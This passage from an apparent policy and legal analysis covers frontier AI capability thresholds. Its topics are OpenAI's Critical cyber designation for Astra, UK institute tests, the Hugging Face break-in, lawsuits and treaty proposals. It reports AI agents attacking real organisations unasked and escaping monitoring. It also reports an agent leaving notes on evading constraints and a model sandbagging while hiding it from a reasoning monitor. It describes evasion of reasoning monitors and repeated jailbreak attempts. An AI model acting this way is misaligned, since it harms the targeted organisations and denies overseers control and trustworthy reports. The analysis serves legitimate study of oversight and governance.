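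OpenAI's summary of its finding is also looser than its definition. It says Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", where the definition says "without human intervention". The browser test fits the looser wording better, because people noticed the missing protections and sent Astra back to work. OpenAI also gave numerical cutoffs for its biological tests, but none in its written account of the cyber tests.

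There is strong evidence that Astra can break into some well-protected systems largely unaided, but extending that to "many" systems required judgement. Given the doubt, OpenAI reasonably chose more protection, although a company that offers security tools may also benefit from announcing that its model is exceptionally good at hacking.

### Why cyber produced a finding and biology did not

OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and 25 days later it found that Astra had reached that level. By contrast, its High label in biology was still precautionary after more than a year.

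Cyber capability is much easier to test than biological capability. In a laboratory, testers can attack real software such as a browser, see within hours whether the attack works, and report the flaws to the software's makers afterwards. Nobody could responsibly make a dangerous pathogen to check a model's advice. Testing for OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold also requires no human volunteers, because the threshold describes a model acting alone, whereas measuring uplift in biology takes long trials with novices.

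In cyber, the precautionary label worked as a temporary measure until better evidence arrived. This is encouraging for anyone who wants thresholds that independent testers can apply. It suggests defining thresholds by tasks that a model completes by itself, where the type of risk allows.

The tests measured technical success, not the harm that would follow. OpenAI's worst scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system costing billions of dollars. Breaking into one browser is a step towards some of these, but does not show how likely any of them is.

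### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been measuring cyber capability independently since 2023. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model. AISI's write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, calls the model a step up over earlier ones. The security blog AppSec Adventures (2026) summarises the figures. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

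OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete the simulation, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Both models performed well above AISI's earlier trends, but AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

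These results make the finding about Astra more believable, because a large jump is more plausible when capabilities were already improving rapidly. They do not confirm it, because they concern earlier models and an undefended network is a poor substitute for the hardened targets in the definition of Critical.

AISI's published work on Astra itself is more relevant to whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough. OpenAI had tested whether models would attack decoy systems when given very hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, while Astra never did. But on 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often than previous OpenAI models.

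The two sets of tests used different situations, so both results can be right. OpenAI had already added a warning to the system card on 9 September that finding no failures in its tests did not establish reliability in other settings. AISI's result weakens the case that Astra would keep behaving well once people were using it.

AISI also found that Astra had become better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and at controlling what it did write. Both could help a model evade monitors that read its reasoning, although AISI did not test whether Astra does so. In OpenAI's own tests, when Astra was told to do badly on a programming test and hide it, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught none of the cases. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did better, and one caught every successful attack on a decoy system.

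### The Hugging Face break-in

While taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) reports that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a "more capable pre-release model". OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

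The break-in showed more clearly than any benchmark had that models could attack a real organisation when nobody had asked them to. Because other models carried it out, it is not direct evidence about Astra, but it does raise a question about those models' designations. OpenAI had assessed Sol as High, and an attack on a reasonably hardened company would be consistent with that. If Hugging Face counted as a fully hardened target, the incident would suggest that OpenAI had placed at least one model too low.

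The incident is stronger evidence about OpenAI's ability to judge its models than about any one threshold. According to Constantin, the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI argues from later testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. This is a weak defence because the agents were running inside the company without those safeguards, where a red line that applied only to public release would not have covered them.

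AISI had a similar failure. Its *Incident Report* describes how security staff detected unusual data transfers on 28 July during a routine cyber test, and found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI deliberately tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Independent testing is still valuable, but the test itself can cause the harm, so a government that wants to verify a cyber threshold needs secure facilities as well as technical skill.

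### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

Anthropic had restricted a model on cyber grounds before OpenAI did. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. Anthropic does not appear to have based that decision on a formal capability threshold. The thresholds it had rewritten in February covered chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research, and its policy had no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks. The lower weapons threshold, CB-1, doesn't explain the restriction either, because Anthropic had made other models generally available under the kind of protections CB-1 calls for.

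Comparison with GPT-5.5 makes it clearer that the decision was informal. Willison (2026), in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, pointed out that AISI had found the two models comparable, yet anyone could use GPT-5.5. Of the two companies, the one without a formal cyber threshold imposed the stricter limit.

This makes the restriction a useful precedent for the consequence of crossing a red line, since it showed that a leading developer could announce a powerful model and withhold it from the public. But it offers almost nothing that another developer could use as a threshold, because it didn't establish how capable a model must be before the same limit should apply. Anthropic also remained free to decide differently next time.

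### Releasing a model at the highest level

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model it had "broadly deployed". The ordinary version allows defensive work, such as checking code for weaknesses, but blocks the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them to approved defenders through its Daybreak programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

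Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, a large improvement on Sol's 59 per cent. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The real risk should be lower, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts for the test and also uses other filters and account monitoring. The release depends on how much lower the risk is, and OpenAI's leadership made that judgement on the advice of the company's own Safety Advisory Group.

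Readers of the earlier policies might not have expected a product to go on sale at Critical, the highest level. When the April 2025 framework came out, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI justified Astra's release by its safeguards alone, without pointing to a rival.

OpenAI argues that the framework worked as intended. The company noticed a dangerous capability before release, disclosed its uncertainty within a day, stopped work that did not meet its new controls, and kept the most dangerous functions from ordinary users. Defenders also gain from the model, which has already found flaws that software makers can now fix.

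A ban that relies on the developer's own finding may discourage honest findings, which is another reason to prefer a consequence short of prohibition. If a Critical determination had permanently barred OpenAI from releasing Astra, the company would have had a strong reason to emphasize Irregular's failed attacks and conclude that the model fell short of the threshold. Because OpenAI could still release the model, it had less reason to understate the model's capabilities.

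OpenAI's framework forbids developing or releasing a Critical model without adequate safeguards, and that rule held up work for several weeks. The objection that the top level now forbids nothing is therefore too strong if taken literally, but the framework does not forbid any capability. There is no level above Critical, so a later model that could break into far more systems than Astra would get the same label and face the same written requirement. OpenAI has also not published what result would make it conclude that safeguards for a Critical model were insufficient.

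OpenAI's defence is convincing if Critical is only a trigger for safeguards, but the objection is a convincing reason not to call it a red line. A government that banned Critical cyber capability today would have to order the withdrawal of a model already in use, exempt that model, or write a higher threshold that no company has yet defined. It could more easily keep OpenAI's definition, which outsiders can test, and forbid release until someone other than the developer had approved the safeguards.

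## Developers' designations as evidence in lawsuits and enforcement

A court can use a designation as evidence without adopting its threshold as law. Anyone suing a developer after an attack would want to show that the company foresaw the danger, and a system card rating the model High would be obvious evidence. As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have ruled on what a designation proves. The clearest attempt to hold a developer to its designation was a watchdog's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model that OpenAI treated as High in cyberattack capability in February. Most government action since then has concerned AI agents that escaped their developers' control.

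### Statements and foreseeable harm

Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered as proof that what it says is true. The Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for statements made by the opposing party, and California has a similar rule. A claimant suing a developer could therefore show the developer's system card to a jury. The developer could still explain or contradict the card, because such statements are evidence but aren't binding.

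Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 would be some evidence that the model had the capability. A precautionary designation is mainly evidence of what the developer knew and what it was unsure about. That can still matter a great deal in a negligence case, where the claimant has to show that the defendant took too little care against a foreseeable risk. A defendant can be required to take precautions even when it is unsure whether the danger is present.

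In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Doubt about a model's capability lowers P without making it zero.

Suppose safeguards cost $20 million a year and would prevent 80 per cent of attacks. Suppose also that, if the model has the dangerous capability, there is a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The safeguards would then save an average of $80 million a year if the developer were certain the model had the capability, and $40 million if it thought the chance was 50 per cent. They would be worth their cost if it put that chance above 25 per cent. The designation alone does not show how likely the developer thought the capability was, so a jury would also need to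 see the developer's reasoning.

### Custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

One company's designation could also help a claimant show what careful developers normally do. The leading American case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by Judge Learned Hand. In 1928, two tugs towing coal barges off the New Jersey coast lost the barges in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed the weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter.

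Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Custom is therefore evidence of what reasonable care requires, but the court makes the final decision.

If a company waits for proof before adding safeguards, a claimant could point out that the leading developers added them as a precaution. The practice of two or three companies may not amount to an industry custom, but it does show that the safeguards are feasible. Even if it is a custom, following it would not fully protect a company, since a court could find the usual filters too weak. A developer could also argue that the custom goes further than reasonable care requires.

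### Safeguards as promises

Developers usually announce safeguards along with a designation, and those announcements can themselves create legal obligations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company's claim to monitor all use of a model it had designated High would be false if it didn't do so, but it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

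It may also be hard to show that the statement mattered to customers. Someone who pays for a chatbot to write emails probably did not choose it for its biological classifiers, although a hospital buying software might care about protection from hackers. SB 53 avoids this problem in California because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks whether or not any customer relied on them.

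Another possible claim is negligent undertaking. Someone who takes on a protective task, even voluntarily, can be liable for doing it carelessly. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim alongside failure to warn. A claimant would generally have to show that the carelessness increased the danger, or that people relied on the protection. A developer that announced filters and then let them fail might meet this requirement if other companies had dropped their own checks because of the announcement.

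### Why later repairs get different treatment

If a shop repairs a broken stair after a customer falls, the customer can't use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 excludes such evidence, partly so that owners aren't afraid to make repairs. The rule doesn't cover safeguards adopted before anyone is hurt, which is when a developer normally adopts safeguards for a new designation. A 1997 amendment made clear that the measure must follow the event that caused the harm, so a measure taken after a product's release but before the injury is outside the rule.

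OpenAI tightened its controls and designated Astra as Critical after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Because the tighter controls came after the attack, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 would probably stop a claimant in a federal negligence case from using them to prove that OpenAI had been careless. The claimant could still use them to show that better controls were feasible if OpenAI denied it.

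The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the attack a "warning shot" and evidence of what capable agents can do without proper safeguards. The rule covers repairs made after an accident, so it does not obviously exclude this description of one. California has its own version of the rule, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 1974 does not apply to strict liability claims over defective products.

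### A poisoning with a chatbot's help

In a hypothetical case, a man with a biology degree uses a chatbot to make a plant toxin and poisons a colleague, who survives with permanent injuries. The developer had designated the model High in biology as a precaution. The developer's classifiers blocked some of the man's questions but not others. The colleague sues the developer for negligence.

Her lawyer would point out that the developer's threshold describes almost exactly this attacker. The company took the danger seriously enough to build classifiers, so it can hardly call the attack unforeseeable or protection impractical. The poisoner's crime does not necessarily excuse the developer, because courts can hold a defendant liable for another person's crime when the defendant should have guarded against the risk of that crime. The lawyer would also have the chat logs, which show the answers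 the classifiers failed to block.

The developer would reply that "cannot rule out" describes the limits of its tests and is not an admission about the model. The phrase would be equally true of a harmless model that nobody had tested well. The developer would also argue that it took more care than the law required, and that a verdict based on its caution would lead other companies to be less cautious.

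The colleague must also prove that the model made a difference. In toxic chemical cases, courts sometimes ask whether exposure more than doubled the risk of an illness, because if it did, the exposure more likely than not caused a particular patient's illness. The same reasoning applies to uplift. If a model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by *k*, the share of successful attacks that would have failed without it is 1 − 1/*k*, which exceeds one half only when *k* is greater than two.

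The laboratory trial with 153 novices estimated that mid-2025 models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. At that rate, the model would have made the difference in about 29 per cent of successes, too few to show that it probably did so in a particular case. At the top of the trial's range, 2.62 times, the share would be about 62 per cent. The trial tested work with viruses, not toxins, so a court would want more specific evidence. The logs might provide it, for example if they record the model correcting a mistake that would have ruined the poison.

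The designation should establish that the harm was foreseeable, but it is almost no evidence of causation. The result ought to depend on how good the classifiers were and whether the answers they failed to block contributed to the harm. A developer that built and ran them carefully should win even though this attacker got past them, because negligence law does not require perfect protection.

### If a rival had no safeguards

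Now suppose the man used a rival company's model, which was equally capable but had no biological safeguards. The rival never designated the model, so the colleague has no statement from the rival to quote. The first developer's system card describes a different model, and it would be hearsay if she offered it to prove what the rival's model could do. Her experts would have to test both models to show that they were equally capable.

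She could still use the card to show that the rival had been warned of the danger and that safeguards were practicable. If the rival replied that many other companies had no such safeguards, she could cite *The T.J. Hooper*. The rival could argue that the first developer was unusually careful. For example, OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent went further than its policy clearly required.

The rival behaved worse, but the colleague has less direct proof of what the rival knew. If a court treated the designation as the main evidence of negligence, it would favour the company that never looked for the danger. The court should instead ask what a reasonable developer would have discovered about the model.

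The first developer could also use the rival's model to defend against the original claim. It could argue that if its classifiers had blocked every question, the poisoner would have got the same help from the unprotected model. A jury that believed this might find that the classifiers' failure did not cause the injury. This is a fair argument about one attacker, but if courts accepted it readily, each careless release would weaken the case for holding every other developer to its own safeguards.

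### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of these ideas came within days of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to prevent models with High cyber capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

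OpenAI answered that it had complied with the law. It argued that the framework required those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had found in its tests that the model lacked this ability, and its Safety Advisory Group had reached the same conclusion. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the report it published with the model.

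Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

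OpenAI therefore treated uncertainty about the same model in two ways. It presumed High cyber capability as a precaution, but did not presume the autonomy that would have triggered the extra safeguards. SB 53 does not require a developer to use the same burden of proof for both. The law enforces whatever the developer's framework requires, and the two sides disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required. A prosecutor would find it hard to win a case that depended on an ambiguous phrase, but the promise would be much less useful if the developer could decide on release day what it meant.

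The dispute was about what OpenAI's framework required once the company had labeled GPT-5.3-Codex High, regardless of whether the label was accurate. A designation is better evidence for a claim about what a developer's framework required than for a claim about a model's actual abilities.

Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could publicise its allegation but not seek penalties itself. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the release appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the complaint has not shown how a court would interpret a designation.

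The Midas Project made further allegations in September. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, OpenAI promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to assign each new model a risk level from one to three in four areas, including loss of control. The group found no such levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed both models under its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework has no separate assessment for loss of control. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the governance document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. If the Midas Project is right, even a prominent designation, such as Critical for Astra, may not satisfy the policy that the state can enforce.

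Much of this scrutiny depends on small groups that read system cards closely. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed two of them, Encode and the Midas Project. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports Calvin's complaint that the subpoenas were intimidation and OpenAI's reply that they concerned its lawsuit with Elon Musk.

### The FTC and state investigators

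On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns possible "unfair or deceptive acts" and harm to consumers. Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that when the investigation became public, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

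The FTC later subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the agency sought marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards. The request could easily cover system cards, and investigators could then compare what the companies promised with what they did. But these press accounts do not mention a capability designation, and there is no public sign yet that the FTC has relied on one. It is also unclear whether any congressional inquiry has.

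State investigators were more specific about what OpenAI knew. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states told OpenAI it had been "on notice of the risks" before the attack on Hugging Face. They cited press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. They did not cite OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol as High, although Sol took part in the attack. In a dispute about containment, specific warnings about escape are better evidence than a general label for hacking ability, which may be why the attorneys general chose them.

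The attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop prompting its models to attempt advanced cyberattacks in internal tests until it could do so safely. OpenAI needs such tests to decide whether a model has reached its Critical threshold, so a long halt would have left the company, and anyone relying on its designations, knowing less about new models. Requiring secure test facilities would reduce the danger and let the tests continue.

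### The pending lawsuits

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its internal policies.

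If OpenAI had rated Sol as High before the test, the rating would support the claim that OpenAI knew the model was dangerous, and it would also show which safeguards OpenAI's policy required. The introduction to California's complaint relies instead on the incidents, the gaps in monitoring and nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state's two claims are under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and that no court has ruled on them.

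OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that OpenAI pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The argument about other laboratories resembles the tug owners' defence in 1932, and *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that it can't succeed by itself. The argument may still help OpenAI, because reasonable care might not have prevented a problem that nobody in the industry has solved.

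Four advocacy groups had sued five AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, a few days earlier. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the incidents and the companies' own warnings of catastrophe, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that the future of AI will go very badly. A statement about the whole future of AI is much less useful than a designation for proving what a company knew about one model.

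Other suits concern harms that the biological and cyber thresholds don't cover. At least eight states accuse OpenAI of harming children and giving adults dangerous advice, according to the Associated Press. An amended complaint from the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) alleges that OpenAI's chief executive bypassed "critical safety protocols" to launch GPT-4o sooner. The plaintiffs in that suit use the company's own safety process as a measure of proper care, but GPT-4o came out before OpenAI had treated any model as High. Florida's June 2026 suit combines claims of deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A designation could support such claims if a model had helped someone make a weapon or hack a system.

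### Whether liability discourages candour

Companies have good reason to expect that claimants will use their disclosures. The advocacy groups quoted an amendment to Anthropic's stock market filing the same week Anthropic submitted it. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California drew on OpenAI's disclosures, including incidents the company had begun to reveal voluntarily. The State of AI, a commentary site, warned before Anthropic's filing that candour about catastrophic risk would give "every plaintiff's lawyer" a written concession.

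A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer not to designate a model unless its policy clearly required it. But withholding a designation would not hide a worrying test result, because claimants can demand internal documents during a lawsuit. A company that had found a danger and published nothing would look worse in court than one that had disclosed it and added safeguards. The greater risk is that companies will test less to avoid creating evidence. Courts can reduce that risk by treating a failure to test as careless in itself.

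There is little sign so far that the threat of liability has stopped developers from making designations. Four weeks after the 15 attorneys general threatened action, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold in a filing that can make it liable to investors for false statements. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the company told those investors it could be sued over harm from its models. However, most of the large suits are too recent to have changed company practice.

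Disclosure duties such as those in SB 53 help because they make withholding information legally risky too. California also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, so the company faces legal trouble for disclosing too little as well as for what it did disclose. But a duty to publish doesn't make a developer choose the more cautious designation. A company could run weak tests, truthfully report that it found nothing, and avoid a designation.

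A safe harbour, which protects people from certain legal consequences if they meet set conditions, could deal with that problem. Congress created one in 1998, when companies were afraid to reveal whether their computers would fail at the start of 2000. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act generally stopped claimants from using a company's disclosure to prove that its contents were true, but let courts limit this protection in cases of bad faith or fraud.

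A similar law for AI could stop claimants from using a precautionary designation to prove that a model had the dangerous capability. They could still use it to show which safeguards the developer had promised and whether it ran them properly. Claimants would lose very little, because a precautionary designation is poor evidence of capability. A broader law that protected developers from negligence claims whenever they designated a model would be a mistake, because a company could then gain immunity just by making the designation, even if it let the safeguards fail.

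## Proposals to turn company thresholds into shared limits, up to December 2026

A court can use a developer's threshold only to decide the case before it, but governments and companies could agree on one that applies to every developer. As of early December 2026, no such agreement appears to exist. The main international texts on red lines mention companies' commitments in general terms or not at all, and none adopts Anthropic's ASL-3 decision or OpenAI's High designation as its limit. At the end of November, OpenAI and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed shared limits. Both kept capability thresholds, but neither asked anyone to adopt the biological thresholds that the two companies had applied in 2025.

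### Red lines from scientists and campaigners

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, who agree on public statements. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, lists five red lines.

| Subject | What the scientists want to rule out | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and self-improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Capability |
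| Power | Actions that unduly increase the system's own power and influence | Behaviour |
| Weapons | Substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Uplift |
| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Capability |
| Deception | A system able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | Capability |

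The scientists wrote this 14 months before Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections, so they had no determination to cite. Their red line on weapons resembles Anthropic's 2023 policy, which also used the phrase "substantially increase", but the scientists give no baseline for measuring the increase and no rule for doubtful cases. It is also unclear whether a model crosses the line if it could help a terrorist but reliably refuses, since such a model does not increase the terrorist's ability.

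The line on cyberattacks is stricter because it forbids the ability itself. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can break into some hardened systems with little human help, could probably cause serious financial losses. If governments had adopted the Beijing wording, OpenAI might have been unable to sell Astra legally, whatever safeguards it added.

At their next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists connected their red lines to company policies. They proposed early-warning thresholds to show when a model might be close to a red line and needed more rigorous checks. They described this approach as building on and harmonising voluntary commitments such as responsible scaling policies. This is clear evidence that they borrowed the companies' use of thresholds as warnings, though not the companies' wording.

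Both companies had made their first biological determinations by the time the group met in Shanghai in July 2025. The scientists based their new statement mainly on evidence that AI systems could deceive people and undermine human control. They asked for verifiable red lines on behaviour that take into account both what a system can do and how inclined it is to do it, whereas a biological designation covers only what it can do.

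The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. They wanted the agreement to build on "voluntary corporate commitments" and hold all advanced developers to shared thresholds. But the call cites no particular threshold or determination.

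Its organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, or on behaviours, such as an AI copying itself without permission or helping people develop weapons of mass destruction. Enforcing the prohibition on helping people develop weapons before an attack would still require a capability test, so this definition does not avoid the difficulty that Anthropic and OpenAI had with uplift. With less than a month left before the deadline, governments did not appear close to an agreement.

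### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution creating a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI. It does not ban any capability, behaviour or use, or mention any company's thresholds.

The dialogue is a forum where governments and others discuss policy. Meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, but this does not commit anyone to a limit. The panel's 40 experts review existing research and write an annual report that is meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

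The panel could bring company determinations to governments' attention, much as the *International AI Safety Report* did. More usefully, it could explain which parts of a determination outsiders can check. But it could not decide that a model had crossed a line. The United States, where the companies that made the first determinations are based, also opposed the appointment of the panel's members.

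### What company conduct counts for in treaty law

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), people who disagree about what a treaty means must consider how the parties have applied it since. This later practice matters most when it shows that the parties agree on an interpretation. A developer is not a party to any treaty, so its determination cannot be practice of this kind.

In 2018 the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, said in its conclusions on treaty interpretation that conduct by non-state actors is not subsequent practice, but may be relevant to assessing the practice of the states party to a treaty. It took the same position that year in its conclusions on customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding.

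The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, requires each party to take the measures needed to prevent anyone on its territory from developing biological weapons. If several governments concluded that this duty covered AI models and ordered ASL-3 protections for any model that its developer could not show to be safe, their orders would be state practice. A tribunal could then read Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 to understand what the governments had required and why, although the decision itself would not be state practice.

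If the governments had done nothing, Anthropic's decision would not have changed what the convention means. According to the Commission, a state's silence can count as accepting another state's practice, but only when the circumstances call for a reaction. A company's system card does not normally call for one. US state laws such as California's SB 53 are closer to what the Commission had in mind, because passing a law is an act of government. But California did not pass SB 53 to apply a treaty, so it is little help in interpreting one.

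### Writing a company's threshold into a treaty

Governments could avoid these arguments by naming a company's threshold in the treaty itself. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea relies on private standards in a similar way. Ships must meet the structural rules of a classification society (a private body that inspects ships) recognised by the government responsible for the ship. Governments can instead use equally safe national standards.

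Classification societies have a conflict of interest because shipowners pay them, but they don't build the ships. A treaty that let Anthropic or OpenAI set the threshold and decide whether its own model had crossed it would give more power than those societies have to a company with a more direct interest in the result. To adopt a company's wording safely, the parties would need to add at least three things.

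- **A fixed version.** Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons three months after introducing it. If a treaty simply referred to "CB-2", Anthropic could change every party's obligations by editing its own policy. The parties could copy a dated version into an annex and revise it themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quick procedure for this, under which a recommended change to a technical annex counts as approved unless a party objects within 90 days.
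- **A common test.** The parties would have to agree on the baseline, on how much help the testers get from software tools, and on whether to remove the model's refusals. Otherwise two governments could apply the same sentence to the same model and reach opposite results.
- **An independent decision-maker.** Somebody other than the developer would have to decide whether the model meets the description. The treaty would also need a rule for results that leave the question open.

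A workable clause might bar each party from allowing a model's release unless a joint technical body had found the model far enough below the CB-2 threshold, as worded in May 2026. The clause would use Anthropic's description of the danger but not its finding that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold, and it would replace Anthropic's safeguards with a prohibition.

### The US–China dialogue

A treaty of this kind would achieve little without the United States and China. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day described the dialogue's subject differently, calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

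The next exchange was due by November. The most relevant public step around that month's Shenzhen summit was the US Treasury Secretary's announcement about sharing methods for evaluating models, which neither government repeated afterwards. Neither government appears to have published a capability limit or mentioned a company's determination. Amodei welcomed the incident hotline, but a hotline is used after something has gone wrong, and the two countries can run one without agreeing on what a model should never be able to do.

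In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Whether they are right depends on how much each government values winning the race. The hypothetical scores below show how much one country values each outcome, and the other country faces the same choice.

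| | Other country restrains itself | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the other country restrains itself, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. A threshold that both countries can check would help, because it gives each better grounds for believing that the other is complying.

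The result changes if a government thinks that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because it expects a decisive military advantage. Racing is then better whatever the other country does, and a treaty would need penalties or continuing benefits to hold. The strongest case for restraint is that the winner of a race might not control what it had built, which makes winning worth less. Developers' determinations are some evidence of danger, but most concern misuse by terrorists and hackers, so they provide little evidence about loss of control.

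### The White House accord

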